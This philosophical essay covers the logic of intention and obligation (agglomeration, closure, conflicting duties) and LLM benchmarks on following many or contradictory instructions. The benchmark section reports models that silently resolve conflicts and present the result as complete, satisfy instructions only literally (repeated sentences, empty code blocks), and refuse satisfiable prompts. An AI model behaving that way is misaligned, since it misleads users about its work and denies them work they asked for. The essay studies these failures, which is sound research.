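Suppose the patient is deciding whether to go to the dentist and whether to have the tooth filled. His decision problem has four groups: {d1, d2}, {d3}, {d4} and {d5}. His only intention world is d1. He intends the visit and the filling because both are true at d1 and the decision problem settles both. He does not intend the pain, because the group {d1, d2} contains one world where the filling hurts and one where it doesn't.

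If an agent's question were only whether to have a tooth filled, it would not settle whether to go to the dentist, and the agent would not intend to go. Beddor and Goldstein rule this out by requiring that a decision problem that settles an end also settle whatever the agent believes is a necessary means to it. They do not require this for side effects. They argue that an agent with limited time is unlikely to reach its end unless it thinks about the means, but can reach it without considering the side effects. The police do not intend there to have been a murder, because a rational agent's decision problem includes only actions that it believes it might control.

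Beddor and Goldstein's theory rejects closure under entailment but keeps agglomeration. They give an agent one decision problem for all its intentions, so intentions agglomerate for the same reason as beliefs that answer the same question. For example, what someone cooks for dinner may limit what he can have for lunch the next day, so he has to choose between combinations of meals.

Distribution is harder to guarantee. If a skier considers only whether to visit both Zermatt and Chamonix, her question does not settle whether she will visit Zermatt. Beddor and Goldstein therefore strengthen the condition by requiring the decision problem to cover the sentence's subject matter, which means settling every basic sentence in it. A problem that covers p∧q then settles both p and q.

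The choice of possible worlds matters more here than in the theory of belief. If the decision problem sorted only the worlds compatible with the patient's beliefs, the only world with a filling would be d1, which is also the only world with pain. Any question that settled whether he gets a filling would also settle whether he feels pain, so the theory would imply that he intends the pain. To avoid this, the theory needs to include worlds such as d2 that the patient has ruled out.

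A patient who thinks carefully about the pain before deciding poses another difficulty, because the pain is then part of the options he is weighing. Beddor and Goldstein suggest excluding from the decision problem anything the agent does not believe will help bring about what it wants overall. They offer this only to show that the theory can incorporate an account of the difference between intending and foreseeing.

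In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) takes another approach to side effects by treating intention as a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative to that action. In *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, Teague doubts that restricting closure to questions fully solves the problem for attitudes in general, since a version of it returns for wondering.

### Intending only one of two equivalent sentences

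Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that Beddor and Goldstein's theory still makes agents intend too much. In one example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes and knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go towards ceremonies" are therefore true at the same worlds, but she need not intend the second. In another example, a dentist tells a patient that he will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. The patient accepts the treatment and intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but he does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them.

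If two basic sentences are true at the same worlds, any partition of the worlds that settles one also settles the other. Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects instead of partitions. Problems can be combined into larger ones, and each sentence has a list of the problems that it at least partly solves. If a sentence partly solves a problem, it also partly solves any larger problem that includes it. The clause for intention is:

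- Iφ is true at w if φ is true at every intention world at w, and φ partly solves the agent's decision problem at w.

We can distinguish three problems for the citizen, namely whether to pay her taxes, how the money is spent, and the combination of the two. "Her taxes are paid" partly solves the first problem and the combination. "Her paid taxes go towards ceremonies" partly solves the second and the combination. If her decision problem is only whether to pay, she intends to pay without intending to fund ceremonies, even though the two sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds.

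Agglomeration and distribution follow from how the lists treat conjunctions. The sentence p∧q partly solves a problem if that problem combines one that p partly solves with one that q partly solves. Combining a problem with itself gives the same problem, so if p and q each partly solve the agent's problem, p∧q does too. Conversely, if p∧q partly solves the agent's problem, p and q each partly solve some part of it and therefore partly solve the whole. The logic also has a restricted closure principle, by which an agent intends any consequence of its intentions that partly solves its decision problem.

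The formalism does little to explain the examples. Khaitovich and Özgün prove completeness with models in which a decision problem is just a list of basic sentences, and a sentence partly solves the problem if every basic sentence it contains is on the list. These models work like awareness models, so we still need to explain why the ceremonies are missing from the citizen's list.

Khaitovich and Özgün's explanation is that the taxpayer controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money. Her payment and the spending on ceremonies always occur together, so this explanation requires a notion of control that depends on what explains each outcome. Her taxes are paid because she decides to pay them, whereas the money goes towards ceremonies because of the monarch's customs.

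### One enormous compound intention

Under agglomeration, an agent with a hundred intentions also intends their conjunction. Khaitovich and Özgün mention Steven Sverdlik's objection that this pressures agents to have one huge compound intention guiding everything they do, which seems implausible and might make it harder for them to get what they want. They cite Jing Zhu's defence of agglomeration and keep the principle, leaving a closer study for later. The objection is serious for an agent that has to list its options, because a single decision problem covering 20 independent yes-or-no choices has over a million of them.

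One reply is to treat agglomeration as a principle about commitment, as Levi treats closure for full beliefs. The agent need not form the compound intention, but its separate intentions commit it to a plan that includes all of them, and it falls short if that plan is impossible. Bratman similarly holds that if an agent rationally intends one action and rationally intends another, it would not be irrational for it to intend both. This does not imply that the agent actually intends both.

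This reply still requires some way to check the whole plan. Van Zee and colleagues build this check into their logic. An agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent only if, according to its beliefs, it could perform all its intended actions together. They state preconditions for whole sequences of actions, because checking each action separately would not be enough. For example, Bobby can afford the groceries or the equipment but not both, so each purchase would pass a separate check.

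A plan can also be possible but unlikely to succeed. Goldstein earlier proposed a preface paradox for intention, in which Ana intends to ski at each of fifteen resorts this winter but knows that she tends to plan too much. Goldstein's view at the time was that Ana does not intend to visit all fifteen, because intentions come in degrees and the conjunction falls below the threshold for intention.

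But we can say that Ana intends all fifteen visits and doubts that she will manage them. Bratman describes someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home while suspecting that he will forget. He also denies that intending to do something requires believing that one is more likely than not to do it, because such beliefs do not agglomerate. If intention does not require confidence of success, Ana's case is not a counterexample to agglomeration, though her plan may still be a bad one.

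### When obligations conflict

An agent can usually abandon an intention, but it may be unable to cancel an obligation. Let O mean "it ought to be that" and ◇ mean "the agent can bring it about that". Suppose that someone ought to do p and ought to do q but cannot do both:

1. Op (assumption)
2. Oq (assumption)
3. ¬◇(p∧q) (assumption)
4. O(p∧q) (agglomeration, from 1 and 2)
5. ◇(p∧q) (ought implies can, from 4)

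Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. If agglomeration and "ought implies can" both hold, no two obligations conflict, so someone who seems to have made two incompatible promises must be wrong about at least one of the obligations.

Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). He compared conflicts of obligation to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. When someone discovers that two of her beliefs conflict, she has a reason to think one is false. But someone who breaks one promise to keep another may rightly regret it, which would be hard to explain if the broken promise had turned out not to matter.

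A logic that drops agglomeration still cannot allow conflicting obligations if it keeps axiom M and the form of D that forbids Oφ together with O¬φ. If an agent ought to do p and ought to do q but cannot do both, then p implies ¬q, so Op gives O¬q by monotonicity, which this form of D forbids together with Oq. A logic that allows conflicts and keeps M can therefore require only that each obligation be possible by itself. Local reasoning fits these conditions, with a separate cluster of worlds for each demand on the agent. Some philosophers also reject distribution for obligations. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but would never finish the review. It may be true that he ought to accept the invitation and write the review, but false that he ought to accept.

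If we never join obligations, too little follows from them. Bas van Fraassen, in "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973), considers someone who must honour his father or his mother, and must not honour his mother. He ought to honour his father, but neither command implies this by itself. Yet joining every compatible pair of obligations produces absurd results when there is a conflict. Suppose Bobby ought to buy groceries and ought not to buy groceries. By monotonicity, Bobby ought to buy groceries or sell the car. This is compatible with not buying groceries, so if we join the two, Bobby ought to sell the car.

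Van Fraassen's theory avoids this by joining the original commands rather than the obligations that follow from them. For a finite list of commands, we can collect commands that the agent could obey together until we cannot add any more. The clause is then:

- Oφ is true if at least one such collection implies φ.

These collections work like the scenarios in van Benthem and colleagues' logic of evidence, except that a belief has to hold in every scenario. John Horty has studied a more cautious theory of obligation that likewise requires every collection to imply φ.

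Suppose Bobby's commands are to buy the groceries, to buy the equipment and to be home by six, and that it can obey any two of them except the two purchases. There are two collections, each containing one of the purchases and the command to be home by six. The theories give different results:

| What Bobby ought to do | One cluster for each command | Some collection | Every collection |
|---|---|---|---|
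| buy the groceries | yes | yes | no |
| buy the equipment | yes | yes | no |
| buy both | no | no | no |
| buy the groceries and be home by six | no | yes | no |
| buy the groceries or the equipment | yes | yes | yes |
| be home by six | yes | yes | yes |

### A model for incompatible goals

An agent that may receive incompatible goals needs two models. Van Fraassen's suits the goals that others give it, because it records both sides of a conflict and still joins the commands that the agent can obey together. The agent's intentions should come from just one collection of compatible commands. They have to form a plan, so a normal logic or one of the question-sensitive logics suits them. The agent has to choose the collection by some means outside both models, such as ranking the commands or asking the owner. After Bobby has bought the groceries, the record still shows that it ought to have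 bought the equipment, so it has a reason to tell the owner that it did not. If Bobby used a single normal logic for both goals and intentions, it could represent the conflict only by having no accessible worlds, and it would then be obliged to do everything.

Neither model specifies which worlds count as possible. Van Zee and colleagues point out that Bobby's two purchases become compatible if Bobby can rob a bank in between. If robbery is the only way to pay for both, a coherent plan to make both purchases implies that Bobby will rob the bank, even if it would rather not. Adding a command not to rob banks doesn't solve the problem in van Fraassen's theory. One collection still contains both purchases but not the new command, so the theory still implies that Bobby ought to rob the bank, and also that it ought not to. To prevent this, the designer would have to rank the prohibition above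 the purchases, or exclude every world with a robbery before working out which commands Bobby can obey together.

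## Instructions that must be satisfied together

Suppose the backup company asks its assistant for a customer email of exactly fifty words that contains no digits and mentions the second building. The assistant accepts each instruction if it takes on the task without objecting to any of them. It satisfies each instruction if it usually gets the length right, usually avoids digits and usually mentions the building. But only the company's goal, a single email that does all three, is a conjunction.

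A single email that satisfies each instruction satisfies all of them. Over many emails, though, each instruction can be satisfied more often than all of them are satisfied together. If an assistant is given three instructions and writes three emails that each break only one, a different one each time, it follows each instruction in two of the three emails but writes no usable email. The emails correspond to the three worlds in the majority model.

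### Up to twelve instructions at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how quickly models' success at following all the instructions in a prompt falls as more are added. The test covers fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 36 kinds of instruction, such as writing an exact number of words or putting sentences in alphabetical order. One sample prompt requires an essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

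A program checks whether each instruction is met, so no model has to judge the results. Another program discards combinations that no response could satisfy. It discarded about 98% of random combinations of twelve instructions, so anyone who combines many formal instructions like these without checking that they are compatible will probably ask for something impossible.

| Instructions at once | Share of individual instructions satisfied | Share of responses that satisfy all |
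|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

These are averages over the fifteen models, which differ a great deal. GPT-5.5 did best, and its joint success rate first fell below one half at seven instructions. For twelve of the models, this happened at three instructions or fewer.

### What the 5.7% can show

If a response satisfies each of eight instructions 41% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all eight with probability 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. If each response instead satisfied either all eight or none, the probability of satisfying all eight would be 41%. In general, this probability can be anywhere from zero to 41%, depending on how success on each instruction is related to success on the others.

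The observed figure is about seventy times what independence would predict, but part of that ratio comes from averaging over models with different success rates. When given eight instructions, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80% of individual instructions, so it would satisfy all eight 17% of the time if successes were independent. The same calculation gives less than 1% for most of the other models.

| Assumption about eight instructions | Joint success |
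|---|---|
| independent, with the average rate for every model | 0.08% |
| independent, with each model's own rate | 1.5% |
| observed | 5.7% |
| all or none in each response | 41% |

Vasileva also measured the correlation between outcomes for 601 pairs of instructions, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the two always succeed or fail together. The average was 0.067, and Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. But even a weak correlation can greatly change the chance that eight instructions all succeed. In the beta-binomial, a standard model, with this correlation between every pair, eight instructions that each succeed 41% of the time would all succeed about 0.5% of the time, six times the rate if they were independent.

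The strongest correlations arise because a single fault can make a response fail several instructions. An acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, also fixes the number of sentences. A response with the wrong number therefore fails both the acrostic and any instruction about sentence count, and the correlation for this pair is 0.50. A response that refuses the task, or that the scoring program cannot read, also tends to fail many instructions at once. Successes can therefore cluster even if the model does nothing to coordinate them.

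The shortfall from 41% also does not show that models have special trouble with conjunction, because unrelated errors on the eight instructions would produce it too. The fall in the individual rate from 71% to 41% is a clearer sign of difficulty. GPT-5.5 satisfied 98.4% of instructions given alone. If it had kept that rate with eight instructions, the expected joint success rate under independence would be 88% instead of 17%.

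### Individual and joint success in older models

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in an earlier set of models. They gave each model the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. The table shows some results for ten instructions, with the individual rate raised to the tenth power for comparison.

| Model | Individual rate | Joint rate | Individual rate to the tenth power |
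|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The assumption that instructions fail independently fits these results much better than it fits the average in Vasileva's test. Harada and colleagues tested it on six models by multiplying the separate success rates of the ten instructions in each prompt and comparing the product with the rate at which the models followed all ten. The product was off by only 0.02 on average when they measured each rate in prompts with nine other instructions, but by 0.34 when they measured each instruction alone. Adding instructions made the models less likely to follow each one, but the failures did not noticeably cluster.

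One instruction can also account for almost all of the joint failure. In a programming test with six style rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the 79-character line limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside the other five. It satisfied 80% of the rules counted individually, but all six in 1% of programs. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports a smaller drop on its benchmark, *MultiCodeIF*, from 54.5% success with one requirement to 18.8% with several.

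A model must satisfy each of ten independent instructions about 99% of the time to satisfy all ten together 90% of the time.

### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first, having the model write a plan before answering, had no consistent effect. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it, although both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always wrote the plan. Allowing longer output helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more, and its joint success then fell below one half at five instructions instead of three.

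The second remedy was to ask the model to check and revise its own response. This added 11.5 percentage points to joint success for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude Opus 4.7.

The third was to generate five responses and count a success if any of them satisfied every instruction. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt would then have a 67% chance of at least one success. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, where the formula predicted 51 to 54. The five responses nearly always differed in wording, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again.

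Specific feedback seems to work better than asking a model to find its own mistakes. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, four rounds of feedback raised the average share of requirements satisfied from 63.0% to 83.4%. This average counts each requirement separately, so the rate of satisfying all of them together would have been lower.

### When the instructions contradict each other

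In the examples so far, some response could always satisfy every instruction. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied requests whose instructions no response can satisfy together. In one, the user asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. The researchers started with 100 requests whose instructions were compatible and made up to nine versions of each, adding one contradictory instruction to each version. This gave 864 requests with a single conflict.

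They first asked models whether each request contained a conflict, using both the conflicting requests and the compatible originals. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, showing almost no ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, since a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67% on an evenly balanced set.

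Models that can detect a conflict often don't mention it when they carry out the request. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in the other 9% it chose a resolution itself and said so. The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six.

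*Silent Arbitration* (2026) finds a similar gap when a prompt assigns two incompatible personas with equal authority. Models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether one response could satisfy both, but 22% of the time in ordinary answers. Another 36% of ordinary answers mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible, and the remaining 42% mentioned none.

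He and colleagues could close most of this gap by adding a prompt that told the model to look for conflicts and ask about them, but the prompt also caused false alarms:

| Model | Asks about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asks about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asks when there is no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
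| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

When instructions conflict and a model answers without asking the user which to follow, it has to break at least one of them. He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. This may be reasonable if the user changed their mind halfway through, but the user may also have forgotten the earlier instruction and still want it followed.

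Vasileva's test includes 444 impossible prompts, on which models followed some types of instruction far more often than others. One kind of prompt forbids the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". Across the fifteen models, responses to prompts with only these two instructions included the required words 73% of the time and never avoided the forbidden letter. When the prompt also contained two to six compatible instructions, responses included the words 82% to 89% of the time and avoided the letter at most 4% of the time. This pattern resembles the ranking that Bobby's designer would need for incompatible commands, but it may only reflect that avoiding a letter throughout a text is harder than including a word once.

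### Failed commitment or failed execution

When a response misses one of eight compatible instructions, the model may have tried to satisfy all eight and made an error of execution. It may instead have pursued each instruction separately, without ever having the goal of satisfying them all together. Or it may have accepted the instruction and then dropped it, which is a failure of commitment.

Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because independent slips make the joint success rate equal to the product of the individual rates whether the model has one goal with eight parts or eight separate goals. Much of the other evidence points to errors of execution. In Vasileva's test, responses to the instruction never to use a word twice had an average partial score of 79%, although only 28% complied fully. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write seven sentences whose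 word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted sentences, counted the words and revised them, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. It evidently understood the instruction and was trying to follow it.

Having models write a plan first did not help, which is weaker evidence in the same direction. If they failed because they never brought the instructions together, a plan should have helped. But a model can write a plan without following it, so the result does not rule out the second explanation.

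Success at following instructions together is not good evidence of a joint goal either. Llama 3.1 405B met the word-count instruction perfectly by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Of the responses that passed the instruction to include code blocks, 82% contained empty blocks. A model can satisfy the conjunction literally while ignoring what the user wanted.

Researchers could test directly whether a model has one joint goal or several separate goals by telling it that a response is worthless if it misses any instruction, and letting it stop and report a failure. If an agent with only the joint goal breaks one of eight instructions, it gains nothing by satisfying the other seven, so it should start again or say that it has failed. An agent with eight separate goals should carry on with the other seven. Neither Vasileva nor Harada and colleagues ran such a test.

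An assistant that accepts a request for one email meeting three conditions is committed to their conjunction, even if nothing inside it represents the three together. If the email misses a condition, that is a failure of performance in Levi's sense, and the assistant remains committed until it corrects the email or withdraws. An assistant that refuses has not taken on the commitment, but its refusal may rest on a mistake. Of the satisfiable prompts that each model failed, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half, and GPT-5.5 refused 17%.

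Nobody can sensibly aim to satisfy contradictory instructions together, just as Bratman's player cannot sensibly intend to hit both targets. The assistant can still tell the user that the instructions conflict. If it notices the conflict, picks one instruction and presents the result as finished, it has failed in its commitment, because the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

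The experiments do not show how often this happens. A model that can identify a conflict when asked about it may miss it while writing an email. Elga and Rayo's access table describes this case well, since the information is available in one situation and not the other. If that account is right, the silence comes from failing to combine the instructions, and a separate check could help.

The review prompt in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates two questions that such a check should cover: whether the user's request conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, and whether the response violates one. The answers can differ because a response can correctly ignore the conflicting part of a request. Where an ordinary program can check the instructions, it is safer than a model for answering the second question. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether responses followed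 ten instructions, it passed 66% of the responses, but only 21% satisfied all ten.
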